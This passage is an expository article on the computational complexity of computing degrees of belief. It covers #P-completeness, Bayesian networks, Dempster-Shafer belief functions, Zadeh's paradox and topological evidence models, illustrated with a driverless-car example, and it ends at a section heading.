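# The computational complexity of computing degrees of belief from evidence

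## Degrees of belief, evidence and the class #P

A degree of belief is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a proposition. Two theories for calculating degrees of belief dominate the literature, Bayesian probability and the Dempster-Shafer theory of belief functions. In both, the obvious calculation can double in length with each additional piece of evidence. Whether this doubling can be avoided is a question for computational complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them.

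*A Belief Model for Conflicting and Uncertain Evidence* (Pinto Prieto, de Haan and Özgün, 2023) describes a driverless car that detects something crossing the road ahead. The car has several classifiers, which are programs that sort sensor readings into kinds of object. One reports a moving object, one a motorbike and one a pedestrian. The object may be a motorbike whose rider wears no helmet, so a classifier trained only on pedestrians picks up human features. The reports have different certainties, from 45% to 90%. The car should stop for a pedestrian or a static object, but not for a moving motorbike.

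Any of the reports might be unsound, so the car has to consider every combination of sound and unsound reports. Three reports give eight combinations. If the moving-object report and the pedestrian report are sound and the motorbike report is not, the object is a moving pedestrian. If only the moving-object report is sound, the object could be anything that moves. If the motorbike and pedestrian reports are both sound, the object is both a motorbike and a pedestrian, which is impossible, so the car needs some policy for contradictions. Each combination has a weight that depends on the certainties of the reports. The degree of belief that a pedestrian is ahead is the sum of the weights of all the consistent combinations that imply a pedestrian is there, rescaled if necessary to make up for the contradictory ones.

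### States, propositions and evidence

The possible states are a finite set *S* of ways the world might be, exactly one of which is actual. In the car example there are six: a pedestrian, a motorbike or some other object, each either static or moving. A proposition is a subset of *S* and is true when it contains the actual state, so "there is a pedestrian ahead" is the set of the two pedestrian states. A piece of evidence consists of a set of states that some source reports to contain the actual one, and a number for how reliable that report is.

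Pinto Prieto (2024), in *Combining Uncertain Evidence*, illustrates this with the board game *Guess Who?*, in which a player narrows down a set of characters by asking yes-or-no questions. One player asks whether the character's name is typically feminine, and the other answers "no, but my certainty is only 0.6". The answer becomes the pair ({Taylor, Gabe, Casey}, 0.6). The remaining 0.4 measures only how unreliable the answer is and does not count as evidence for the characters outside the set. Pieces of evidence can also contradict one another when their sets have no state in common, as when one witness in court supports a claim and another supports its negation, each with a certainty of 0.8.

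A Bayesian agent begins with a prior, a probability for each possible state before the evidence comes in. It ends with a posterior, the probability of a proposition after conditioning the prior on the evidence. Write $P(s)$ for the prior probability of state $s$, and $P(e\mid s)$ for the probability that evidence $e$ would turn up if $s$ were actual. Bayes' formula then gives the posterior of a proposition $A$:

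$$P(A\mid e)=\frac{P(e\mid A)\,P(A)}{P(e)}=\frac{\sum_{s\in A}P(s)\,P(e\mid s)}{\sum_{s\in S}P(s)\,P(e\mid s)}$$

Suppose that one object in ten on this stretch of road is a pedestrian, and that the classifier reports "pedestrian" for 80% of pedestrians and for 20% of everything else. After one such report, the posterior probability that the object is a pedestrian is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. This is easy to calculate because the denominator has only two terms. But if each state specifies *n* separate yes-or-no facts, there are $2^n$ states, and the denominator has a term for each. This sum over states grows in the same way as the car's sum over combinations of reports.

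### Polynomial and exponential time

If each of *n* pieces of evidence is either sound or unsound, there are $2^n$ combinations. The table compares $2^n$ with $n^3$ and shows how long a computer would take to go through all the combinations at a billion per second.

| Pieces of evidence | $n^3$ | Combinations, $2^n$ | Time for all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8,000 | 1,048,576 | about a millisecond |
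| 40 | 64,000 | about 1.1 trillion | about 18 minutes |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | about $1.3\times10^{30}$ | about 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware barely helps, since a machine a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more pieces of evidence in the same time.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if there is a fixed polynomial *p* such that it stops within *p*(*n*) steps on every input of length *n*. It takes exponential time if the number of steps grows like $c^n$ for some constant $c > 1$, such as $2^n$. By convention, theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, although one that takes $n^{100}$ steps is useless in practice. The convention is attractive because, as Jerrum's textbook chapter *#P-completeness* explains, the class of polynomial-time problems should be the same whichever reasonable step-by-step computer we use to define it.

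A sum with $2^n$ terms may still be easy to compute if there is a shortcut. The determinant of an *n* × *n* matrix is a sum of *n*! terms, which is more than $2^n$ for any *n* above 3, but Gaussian elimination computes it in roughly $n^3$ steps. Showing that a shortcut is unlikely requires a way to compare the difficulty of problems.

### Certificates: P, NP and #P

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate, a piece of data that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Anyone who has a list of 300 names can check it with 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, but nobody knows a way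 to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") keeps the checker and replaces "is there a certificate?" with "how many are there?". Valiant (1979), in *The Complexity of Computing the Permanent*, introduced it. Take any polynomial-time checker *C* and any polynomial *p* that limits the length of certificates. The function

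$$f(x)=\text{the number of strings } w \text{ of length at most } p(|x|) \text{ for which } C \text{ accepts } (x,w)$$

is in #P, and #P contains nothing else. Here |*x*| is the length of the input *x*.

Logical formulas give the standard example. The input is a formula, a certificate is an assignment of true or false to its variables, and the checker substitutes the values and sees whether the formula comes out true. Consider

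(*x* or *y*) and (not-*x* or *z*).

Four of the eight possible assignments to the three variables satisfy the formula. If *x* is true, the first bracket holds and the second requires *z* to be true, so *y* can take either value, giving two solutions. If *x* is false, the second bracket holds and the first requires *y* to be true, so *z* can take either value, giving two more. The answer to the decision problem, SAT, is "yes", which any one solution shows, and the answer to the counting problem, #SAT, is 4.

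Dividing a count of this kind by the total number of assignments gives a probability. If a fair coin toss sets each variable, the formula is true with probability 4/8. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, give an example closer to engineering, in which each node of a network fails with probability 1/2 and the task is to find the probability that a working path still connects two particular nodes. This probability is the number of surviving networks that contain such a path, divided by the number of all possible surviving networks.

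Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because a solution exists exactly when the count is not zero. Let FP be the class of functions computable in polynomial time. If #P equals FP, then P equals NP. Nobody knows whether the converse holds, so counting might be hard even if P equals NP.

### Reduction and completeness

No one has yet proved that any function in #P lacks a polynomial-time algorithm, but theorists can use reductions to prove that one function is at least as hard as another. A reduction from *g* to *f* is a polynomial-time algorithm for *g* that may call a hypothetical subroutine for *f*, known as an oracle, with each call counting as a single step. If *f* has a polynomial-time algorithm, replacing the oracle with that algorithm gives a polynomial-time algorithm for *g*.

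A function is #P-hard if every function in #P reduces to it, and #P-complete if it is also in #P. A polynomial-time algorithm for one #P-complete function would therefore give one for every function in #P.

The function #SAT is #P-complete. Stephen Cook's construction from the theory of NP-completeness turns a checker and its input into a formula that describes a run of the checker step by step. Arora and Barak point out that the formula's satisfying assignments correspond one to one with the certificates that the checker accepts, so counting the assignments also counts the certificates.

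Some reductions need more than one call to the oracle. Valiant gives one that uses an oracle for counting the solutions of formulas that contain no "not". Such a formula always has a solution, since making every variable true satisfies it, but the oracle can be used to count the solutions of an ordinary formula *F*. The reduction replaces each variable *v* with two new ones, $v^+$ for "*v* is true" and $v^-$ for "*v* is false". *G* is the rewritten formula together with the condition that at least one variable of each pair is true, and *H* is the statement that some pair has both variables true. Neither contains a negation. The solutions of *F* match the solutions of *G* that violate *H*, so their number is the count for *G* minus the count for "*G* and *H*". In the three-variable example above, *G* has 21 solutions and 17 of these also satisfy *H*, which leaves the 4 solutions of *F*.

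### Where deciding is easy and counting is hard

Unsurprisingly, the counting version of an NP-complete problem is usually #P-complete. Valiant made the more striking discovery that some problems with easy decision versions also have #P-complete counting versions.

Suppose there are *n* workers, *n* jobs and a list of who can do what. A perfect matching gives every worker one job and every job one worker. Polynomial-time algorithms can tell whether a perfect matching exists. Now write the list as a matrix *A* of 0s and 1s, where the entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if worker *i* can do job *j*. The number of perfect matchings is the permanent of *A*,

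$$\mathrm{perm}(A)=\sum_{\sigma}\;\prod_{i=1}^{n}A_{i,\sigma(i)},$$

where σ runs over all *n*! ways of rearranging the numbers 1 to *n*. Each term is 1 if that rearrangement gives everyone a job they can do, and 0 otherwise. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The determinant is *ad* − *bc*, and for larger matrices too the only difference lies in the signs. The determinant takes polynomial time; Valiant proved that the permanent, even for matrices of 0s and 1s, is #P-complete.

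The proof turns a formula into a matrix with entries between −1 and 3. Its permanent equals the number of satisfying assignments multiplied by $4^t$, where *t* is twice the number of variable occurrences in the formula, minus the number of clauses (the bracketed parts). The running example has four occurrences, two clauses and four satisfying assignments, so *t* is 6 and the permanent is 4,096 × 4 = 16,384. Most of the proof is about using the negative entries to make the terms of the sum that match no satisfying assignment cancel each other. A further step replaces the matrix with a larger one that has only 0s and 1s.

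For decades after that, no one could rule out a short recipe for computing the permanent using only additions and multiplications. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that there is none. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the permanent, unlike the determinant, has no arithmetic circuits of polynomial size. The proofs cover every number system except those in which 1 + 1 = 0, where the permanent equals the determinant because plus and minus coincide. The theorem is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It does not settle whether #P equals FP, because an ordinary algorithm can do more with a number's digits than add and multiply.

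Valiant found the same gap between deciding and counting in very simple formulas. If every clause joins two variables with "or" and no variable is negated, as in (*x* or *y*) and (*y* or *z*), finding a solution is trivial, but counting the solutions is #P-complete.

Formulas in disjunctive form, a list of "and" terms joined by "or", behave in the same way. Such a formula has a solution as soon as one of its terms is free of contradiction, and one can check the terms one by one. But the negation of the running example is the disjunctive formula

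(not-*x* and not-*y*) or (*x* and not-*z*),

whose solutions are precisely the 8 − 4 = 4 assignments that make the original false. Anyone who could count the solutions of disjunctive formulas could subtract the result from $2^n$ and so solve #SAT. This case matters for evidence, because the grounds for a proposition tend to come in disjunctive form: this group of reports would establish it, or that group would.

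A construction in Arora and Barak helps explain why counting solutions can be so much harder than deciding whether one exists. Deciding whether a directed graph contains a cycle takes linear time, but deciding whether it contains a cycle that visits all *n* nodes exactly once is NP-complete. The construction replaces every edge with a small network that has $2^m$ routes through it, so a cycle of length *k* in the original graph becomes $(2^m)^k$ cycles in the new one. If *m* is large enough, a single cycle through all *n* nodes contributes more to the count than all the shorter cycles combined, so the total number of cycles reveals whether such a cycle exists.

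Valiant's second paper of the same year, *The Complexity of Enumeration and Reliability Problems* (1979), added many natural counting problems that had shown no earlier sign of being intractable. *#P-completeness* lists the few tractable exceptions, which are counting the spanning trees of a graph, counting the perfect matchings of a graph that can be drawn without crossing lines, and a handful of closely related problems.

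### Majority questions and Toda's theorem

An agent may only need to know whether a proposition is more likely than not, rather than the exact degree of belief. The class PP contains yes-or-no problems of this type, where the answer is yes if the checker accepts more than half of all possible certificates. Solving one amounts to computing the leading binary digit of a #P count.

In the worst case, the agent saves very little computation by asking only whether a count exceeds a threshold instead of asking for the exact count. Beame (2016), in *The Complexity of Counting II*, uses binary search to prove that an oracle for PP and an oracle for #P have the same power. The agent asks whether the count exceeds half of its possible range, then asks about the midpoint of the half that remains, and so on. A count with 100 binary digits takes about 100 questions. Padding the list with dummy certificates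 that the checker always accepts or always rejects turns any threshold question into a majority question. Therefore, PP equals P if and only if #P equals FP.

Near-ties make majority questions hard. If the checker accepts 90% of the certificates, a modest random sample will show which side has the majority. PP also includes problems in which one certificate out of $2^{100}$ decides the majority, and sampling doesn't help with those.

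By Toda's theorem, proved in 1989, a polynomial-time algorithm with a #P oracle can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a family of classes that begins with P and NP and goes on to questions with alternating quantifiers. An NP question has the form "is there a *w* that the checker accepts?". One level up, the form is "is there a *w* such that, for every *v*, the checker accepts the pair?", much as a chess player looks for a move that works against every reply. Higher levels allow any fixed number of alternations. De Campos, Stamoulis and Weyland (2013) note in *A Structured View on Weighted Counting with Relations to Quantum Computation* that a single call to the oracle is enough. Few had expected Toda's result, since counting and alternation do not look comparable. The theorem also indicates how hard the car's problem is. Pinto Prieto and colleagues prove that computing degrees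 of belief in their model is #P-complete in general, so a polynomial-time method that worked for every body of evidence would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in the hierarchy.

### Worst cases and growing inputs

Hardness of this kind concerns the worst case as inputs grow. If a function has no polynomial-time algorithm, then for any polynomial, every algorithm that computes the function correctly has a running time that exceeds that polynomial on some inputs. Most inputs might still be easy, and we cannot infer how hard the computation is for one particular body of thirty reports.

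Random inputs do not always make the problem easier, however. *#P-completeness* gives a theorem about permanents in arithmetic modulo a prime number. If a fast algorithm gets the permanent right for all but a fraction 1/(3(*n* + 1)) of *n* × *n* matrices, then every function in #P has a fast randomised algorithm. To find the permanent of any matrix *A*, pick a random matrix *R* and run the algorithm on *A* + *R*, *A* + 2*R* and so on up to *A* + (*n* + 1)*R*. Each of these matrices is random when taken alone, so the algorithm probably gets all of them right. The answers lie on a polynomial of degree at most *n*, and its value at zero is the permanent of *A*. The argument does not carry over to matrices of 0s and 1s, because adding multiples of *R* produces other entries.

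These results are conditional, because whether P equals NP and whether #P equals FP are both open questions. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ but expects no proof in his lifetime. He adds that if they are equal, the algorithm that shows it might be too slow for anyone to use, and that if they differ, solvers could still do well on the problems people care about.

"#P-complete" also does not mean "takes exponential time", although people often read it that way. Until October 2026 most theorists assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem with three literals (variables or negated variables) in each clause, needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant *c* above zero. The hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that detects and counts solutions, with an exponent that grows more slowly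 than any fixed proportion of *n*. OpenAI's algorithm does the same for any fixed clause length, in time about $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ according to Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Both bounds are still far from polynomial.

They also make no difference to any calculation that an agent could carry out. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) points out that a bound of this form gives no information about any particular input size. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that its algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in the memory of any computer.

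## Writing a belief computation as a count

Complexity theory can classify a belief computation only once someone has written it as a count. Bayesians sum over states of the world. Dempster-Shafer theory sums over combinations of sound and unsound reports, as in the driverless car example. A logic-based approach counts the states compatible with a knowledge base. In all three, the degree of belief is the sum over cases that favour the proposition divided by the sum over all cases that the evidence leaves open.

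### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables in which an arrow runs from each variable to those that directly depend on it. Each variable has a table that lists its probabilities for every setting of its parents, the variables with arrows into it. The probability of a complete state is the product of one entry from each table:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid \text{parents of }x_i)$$

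Suppose a car has a camera alarm and a radar alarm for pedestrians, and the network has an arrow from "pedestrian" to each alarm. The prior probability of a pedestrian is 0.1. The camera alarm fires with probability 0.9 if there is a pedestrian and 0.2 if there is not. For the radar alarm, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1. If both alarms fire, the state with a pedestrian has weight 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072, and the state without one has weight 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.018. The posterior probability of a pedestrian is therefore 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018) = 0.8.

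This posterior can be computed by counting over 1,000 equally likely cases. There is a pedestrian in 100 of them, and both alarms fire in 72 of those. Both alarms also fire in 18 of the 900 cases without a pedestrian, so the probability of a pedestrian when both fire is 72 out of 90. The same method works for any probabilities that are fractions.

Now add something that the car can't observe, such as whether the camera lens is wet. Say it is wet half the time, and that the camera alarm then fires for 85% of pedestrians and 30% of other objects, against 95% and 10% with a dry lens. The weight for a pedestrian becomes a sum of two terms, 0.034 + 0.038, and the weight for anything else becomes 0.0135 + 0.0045. The posterior is still 0.8, but the calculation has four terms instead of two. In general, if *h* runs over the settings of the hidden variables,

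$$P(a\mid e)=\frac{\sum_{h}P(a,h,e)}{\sum_{a'}\sum_{h}P(a',h,e)}$$

With *n* hidden yes-or-no variables the numerator has $2^n$ terms.

This set-up gives the probability that the proposition is true, which an agent can multiply directly by the gains and losses from an action. But somebody has to fill in every table, including the priors, even where there are no data.

### Dempster-Shafer belief functions

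Dempster-Shafer theory attaches weight to sets of states instead of single states. A mass function *m* gives every set of states a number from 0 to 1. The numbers add up to 1, and the empty set gets 0. The mass of a set is the support for that set as a whole, with no view on which of its members is actual. The degree of belief in a proposition *P* is the total mass of the sets that imply it:

$$\mathrm{Bel}(P)=\sum_{A\subseteq P}m(A)$$

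A report that the actual state lies in *E*, with certainty *p*, becomes a mass function with $m(E)=p$ and $m(S)=1-p$. The remainder goes to the set of all states, where it supports nothing in particular. Dempster's rule combines two independent mass functions. For every non-empty set *C*,

$$(m_1\oplus m_2)(C)=\frac{1}{1-\kappa}\sum_{A\cap B=C}m_1(A)\,m_2(B),\qquad \kappa=\sum_{A\cap B=\emptyset}m_1(A)\,m_2(B)$$

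Here κ is the conflict, the total weight of the contradictory combinations, and the rule applies only when κ < 1. Dividing by 1 − κ distributes that weight among the other combinations in proportion to their own weights.

In the car example of Pinto Prieto and colleagues, the certainties are 0.9 for "moving object", 0.75 for "motorbike" and 0.45 for "pedestrian". A combination's weight is the product of the certainty of each sound report and one minus the certainty of each of the others. If only the first report is sound, the weight is 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.55.

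| Sound reports | Weight | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01375 | Nothing |
| Moving | 0.12375 | Moving object |
| Motorbike | 0.04125 | Motorbike |
| Pedestrian | 0.01125 | Pedestrian |
| Moving, motorbike | 0.37125 | Moving motorbike |
| Moving, pedestrian | 0.10125 | Moving pedestrian |
| Motorbike, pedestrian | 0.03375 | Contradiction |
| All three | 0.30375 | Contradiction |

The conflict is 0.03375 + 0.30375 = 0.3375, which leaves 0.6625 for the consistent combinations. Three of these imply that the object is moving, so Bel(moving) = 0.59625 / 0.6625 = 0.90. Two imply that it is a pedestrian, so Bel(pedestrian) = 0.1125 / 0.6625, or about 0.17. Pinto Prieto and colleagues report 0.88 and 0.16 because they round the weights before dividing.

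Multiplying every weight by 8,000 turns this into a count of whole cases. Of 8,000 equally likely cases, 5,300 are consistent, and 900 of those imply a pedestrian.

The same calculation gives a belief of about 0.62 that the object is not a pedestrian. The two beliefs add up to 0.79, and the remaining 0.21 is uncommitted. The plausibility of a proposition is 1 minus the belief in its negation, so "pedestrian", which has a belief of 0.17, has a plausibility of 0.38.

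In *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, this gap attracted Gordon and Shortliffe, who were looking for a better way to handle uncertainty in MYCIN, a program that diagnosed infections. A laboratory smear may show that an organism is gram-negative, which narrows the possibilities to a group but does not show which member is likelier. A Bayesian might divide the weight equally within the group, but then ignorance looks the same as knowing that all members are equally likely.

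They work through a simplified case of a patient with jaundice, which has four possible causes: hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones and pancreatic cancer. One observation supports "hepatitis or cirrhosis" to degree 0.6. Another counts against hepatitis to degree 0.7, so it supports the other three causes as a group to that degree. Combining the two puts 0.42 on cirrhosis, although neither observation singles it out. A third observation supports hepatitis to degree 0.8. The conflict is 0.56, and after rescaling, the belief in hepatitis is about 0.55 and its plausibility about 0.68.

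One way to interpret a degree of support is to compare the evidence with a randomly coded message, whose meaning depends on chance (Denœux, 2020). Evidence that supports hepatitis to degree 0.8 is as strong as a message that has an 80% chance of meaning "hepatitis" and otherwise means nothing.

Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, interprets the same numbers as probabilities of provability. Suppose that each of several sets of axioms has some probability of being the right one. Bel(*A*) is then the probability that the axioms prove *A*, and Dempster's rule conditions this probability on the axioms being consistent. Pearl, who favours Bayesian methods, doubts that this is usually the quantity an agent needs. An engineer testing a circuit wants to know how likely a component is to be faulty, not how likely it is that the evidence rules out every other explanation. In the car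 example, 0.17 is the probability that the reports establish that a pedestrian is there, and the probability that a pedestrian is there could be higher.

Pearl also shows that belief functions cannot express some ordinary kinds of partial knowledge. Suppose we know that each of two events has probability 1/2 and nothing about how they are related. Any of the four joint outcomes might have probability zero, so each should get belief 0. But each event and each negation covers two outcomes and should get belief 1/2. These four pairs of outcomes would then each need a mass of 1/2, for a total of 2, even though masses must sum to 1.

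### Belief as a proportion of models

Logicians often start from a knowledge base, a set of statements that the agent accepts. Its models are the states in which all the statements are true. The degree of belief in a proposition can be defined as the proportion of these models in which the proposition is true.

If the knowledge base is the earlier formula (*x* or *y*) and (not-*x* or *z*), the degree of belief in *z* is 3/4, because *z* is true in three of the formula's four solutions. Computing this takes two calls to a counting procedure, one for the formula and one for the formula together with *z*. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, reduces both this kind of belief and inference in Bayesian networks to counting the solutions of logical formulas. *Probabilistic Inference and Accuracy Guarantees*, a presentation on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website,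 covers both hard and soft constraints. With hard constraints the probability is a ratio of numbers of solutions, and with soft constraints it is a ratio of the solutions' total weights. Computing these total weights is known as weighted model counting.

*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) extends the idea to knowledge bases that contain statistics. Its example is a doctor who knows that about 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis and that Eric has jaundice. In the paper's random-worlds method, a world specifies all the properties of each of *N* individuals, and all worlds are equally likely. The agent rules out the worlds that are incompatible with the knowledge base, and its degree of belief in a proposition is the fraction of the remaining worlds in which the proposition is true. Since the agent rarely knows *N*, the method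 takes the limit of this fraction as *N* grows.

If Eric is one of 10 patients with jaundice and exactly 8 of them have hepatitis, there are 45 ways to choose the 8. Eric is included in 36 of these, so the degree of belief that he has hepatitis is 36/45 = 0.8. Bacchus and colleagues say "approximately 80%" because an exact 80% would imply that the number of patients with jaundice is a multiple of five. Approximate proportions also let them include rules of thumb such as "birds typically fly", which they write as "the proportion of birds that fly is approximately 1".

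The method does not require a prior from the agent, since Bacchus and colleagues assume that the knowledge base already contains everything the agent knows. They prove that, under the method, specific statistics take precedence over general ones and irrelevant information has no effect. Earlier theories had to add these properties as separate principles. The method is based on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour one. This principle leads to paradoxes in infinite and continuous spaces, and Bacchus and colleagues defend it only for finite collections of worlds.

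Even there, the degree of belief depends on how finely the world is divided into states. Two of the car's six states contain a pedestrian, so the degree of belief in a pedestrian before any evidence is 1/3. If the designer splits "other object" into animals and debris, there are eight states and the degree of belief falls to 1/4, although the car has learned nothing about the road.

### Zadeh's two doctors

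The best-known objection to Dempster's rule, from Zadeh's *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986), concerns the rescaling. R Project's *Zadeh Example*, from an R package's documentation, illustrates it with two doctors who examine a patient. One gives a probability of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The only diagnosis both consider possible is the tumour, with weight 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales, so the belief in a tumour becomes 1, although both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely.

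One reply is that the example misdescribes the doctors. *Peeling algorithm on Zadeh's Example* recounts a similar argument that Rolf Haenni made in 2005. Each doctor gives no weight to the other's main diagnosis. If both are completely reliable, the tumour is the only possibility left, however unlikely it seemed, and a Bayesian who multiplied the same numbers would reach the same conclusion. If each doctor instead has a 10% chance of being unreliable, a tenth of each doctor's mass moves to the set of all diseases. Dempster's rule then gives about 0.47 each to meningitis and concussion and about 0.01 to a tumour.

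Other writers change the rule:

- Yager's rule moves the conflict to the set of all states. For the two doctors, this leaves 0.9999 uncommitted.
- The unnormalised rule leaves the conflict on the empty set, where it measures how badly the sources disagree. Pichon and Denœux (2010), in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*, derive it from a principle of least commitment.
- The disjunctive rule takes unions instead of intersections, which suits an agent who assumes only that at least one source is reliable. It gives 0.9801 to "meningitis or concussion" and 0.0001 to a tumour. R Project's belief network for the two doctors has the same results.

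Pearl's analysis helps show when the original rule is appropriate. If the reports are coded messages from a single consistent source, their true meanings cannot contradict each other, so the agent can rule out any contradictory combination as a wrong decoding. In a construction project, however, several resources may become unavailable at once and make the schedule impossible. Because this can really happen, conditioning on its absence would hide the risk.

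Some critics reject the rule altogether. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* argues that it cannot handle conflict between sources and that one source can determine the result, and recommends the PCR5 rule instead. Zadeh's example alone does not justify rejecting the rule, because a modest allowance for error removes the paradox. But it does show that the output can be extremely sensitive to whether a mass is zero or just small.

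### Evidential demands

How an agent should treat contradictory evidence may also depend on what it will use its beliefs for. Pinto Prieto and colleagues compare two cars with the same sensors. A fully autonomous car should stop at the slightest evidence of danger, but a driver-assist car only alerts a human driver, who would be distracted by frequent false alarms. Their multi-layer belief model includes this difference in the calculation.

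In this model, an argument is either the set of all states or any non-empty set built from the reported sets by intersections and unions. An agent's evidential demands determine which arguments it accepts as justifications. The autonomous car accepts every argument, while the driver-assist car accepts only those that share a state with every other argument. Since "moving pedestrian" and "moving motorbike" are both arguments, a set must contain both of these states for the driver-assist car to accept it. The car therefore accepts "moving object" but not "pedestrian" or "motorbike".

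The model also needs an allocation function *f*, which assigns each combination of reports to a set of states. The intersection is one option and the union is another. A compromise, the smallest dense set, is the smallest argument from the combination that is consistent with every other argument from it. It equals the intersection when the reports agree. For "motorbike" and "pedestrian" it is "motorbike or pedestrian", and for all three reports it is "moving motorbike or moving pedestrian". If *J* is the collection of accepted justifications and δ(**E**) the weight of a combination **E** from the earlier table, then

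$$\mathrm{Bel}_J(f,P)=\frac{\sum_{f(\mathbf{E})\in J,\;f(\mathbf{E})\subseteq P}\delta(\mathbf{E})}{\sum_{f(\mathbf{E})\in J}\delta(\mathbf{E})}$$

This is again a ratio of two weighted counts. For the two cars it gives:

| Allocation | Autonomous: moving | Autonomous: pedestrian | Driver-assist: moving | Driver-assist: pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Union | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0 |
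| Smallest dense set | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0 |

The values are calculated from the definitions without intermediate rounding. For the autonomous car example with unions, Pinto Prieto and colleagues report 0.59 and 0.11, which do not follow from their definitions.

With the autonomous car's demands and intersections, the model is exactly Dempster's rule. The driver-assist car has no belief in either a pedestrian or a motorbike, because the two reports exclude each other and so neither can be a justification. Pinto Prieto and colleagues find the lack of belief in a pedestrian reasonable because the evidence for a motorbike is stronger. But that belief would stay at zero even if the pedestrian report had a certainty of 0.99, when a driver might well want an alert. Pinto Prieto defines a series of intermediate demands, in which an argument has to be consistent only with combinations of up to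 *k* reports, but the certainties still don't affect what counts as a justification.

Pinto Prieto's thesis applies the model to a viral video from 2022, in which the screen of a car on autopilot showed a horse-drawn carriage by turns as a truck, a pedestrian and a car. In a simplified version, the sensors report a human silhouette with certainty 0.9, two back wheels and a large height with 0.65, and two back wheels and a medium width with 0.7. The conflict is about 0.81. Dempster's rule gives a belief of about 0.49 in a pedestrian (the thesis prints 0.47), and switching to smallest dense sets reduces it to 0.09. Part of the conflict arises only because the example treats the features as mutually exclusive states, although a carriage has both a human silhouette and wheels. As with Zadeh's doctors, a better list of states might help more than a different rule.

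The two cars' reports fit the model because each names a single set with a certainty below 1. The diagnoses by Zadeh's doctors do not, because each divides all the weight between two diseases. Within these limits, the extra flexibility does not increase the worst-case complexity, because computing beliefs by Dempster's rule alone is already #P-complete.

### Yes-or-no belief in polynomial time

An agent can avoid the large sum by dropping the certainties attached to its evidence. Topological models of evidence, a framework from formal epistemology, represent evidence only as sets of states. The agent believes a proposition *P* if some argument implies *P* and is consistent with every other argument. The agent's beliefs are then consistent with one another even if its evidence is contradictory.

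There are exponentially many combinations of reports to consider, but one set settles every question. Among the arguments that are consistent with all the others there is a smallest one, *M*, and the agent believes *P* exactly when *M* is a subset of *P*. Pinto Prieto gives an algorithm that finds *M*:

1. Group together states that belong to exactly the same pieces of evidence.
2. For each group, take the intersection of all the pieces of evidence that contain it.
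3. Keep the group if this intersection contains nothing else.
4. Let *M* be the union of the groups kept, and check whether *M* is a subset of *P*.

The thesis illustrates this with seven states, *a*, *a′*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *d′* and *e*, and three pieces of evidence: {*a*, *a′*, *b*}, {*b*, *c*, *d*, *d′*} and {*d*, *d′*, *e*}. The states *a* and *a′* always occur together, as do *d* and *d′*, so the states form five groups.

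| Group | Intersection of the evidence that contains it | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, *a′* | {*a*, *a′*, *b*} | No |
| *b* | {*b*} | Yes |
| *c* | {*b*, *c*, *d*, *d′*} | No |
| *d*, *d′* | {*d*, *d′*} | Yes |
| *e* | {*d*, *d′*, *e*} | No |

So *M* is {*b*, *d*, *d′*}, and the agent believes every proposition that contains these three states. If intersecting two sets counts as one step, the number of steps is proportional to *n* × *ℓ* for *n* states and *ℓ* pieces of evidence. Counting every comparison of individual states multiplies this by at most a factor of *n*, so the total is still polynomial.

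For the driverless car, *M* consists of "moving pedestrian" and "moving motorbike", so the car believes that the object is moving but does not believe that it is a pedestrian or that it is a motorbike. When the driver-assist car uses smallest dense sets, it has a degree of belief above zero in exactly the propositions that the driverless car believes. The algorithm can therefore tell whether that degree is positive without adding up any weights. Deciding whether it exceeds one half would require adding them up, and near-ties make such majority questions hard.

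Without the weights, however, a very doubtful report matters as much as a nearly certain one. Suppose another sensor reports a static object with a certainty of 0.05. Under Dempster's rule, the belief that the object is moving falls only from 0.90 to about 0.895. In the topological model, *M* grows to include static pedestrians and static motorbikes, and the car no longer believes that the object is moving.

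## Showing that the computation is hard, and what that rules out

To prove that computing degrees of belief is hard, one has to reduce a #P-complete counting problem to a question about degrees of belief. Writing the belief computation as a count shows only that an oracle for #P would be enough to carry it out. The computation could still be easy, because some sums with enormously many terms, such as the determinant, can be computed quickly.

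### Turning a formula into evidence

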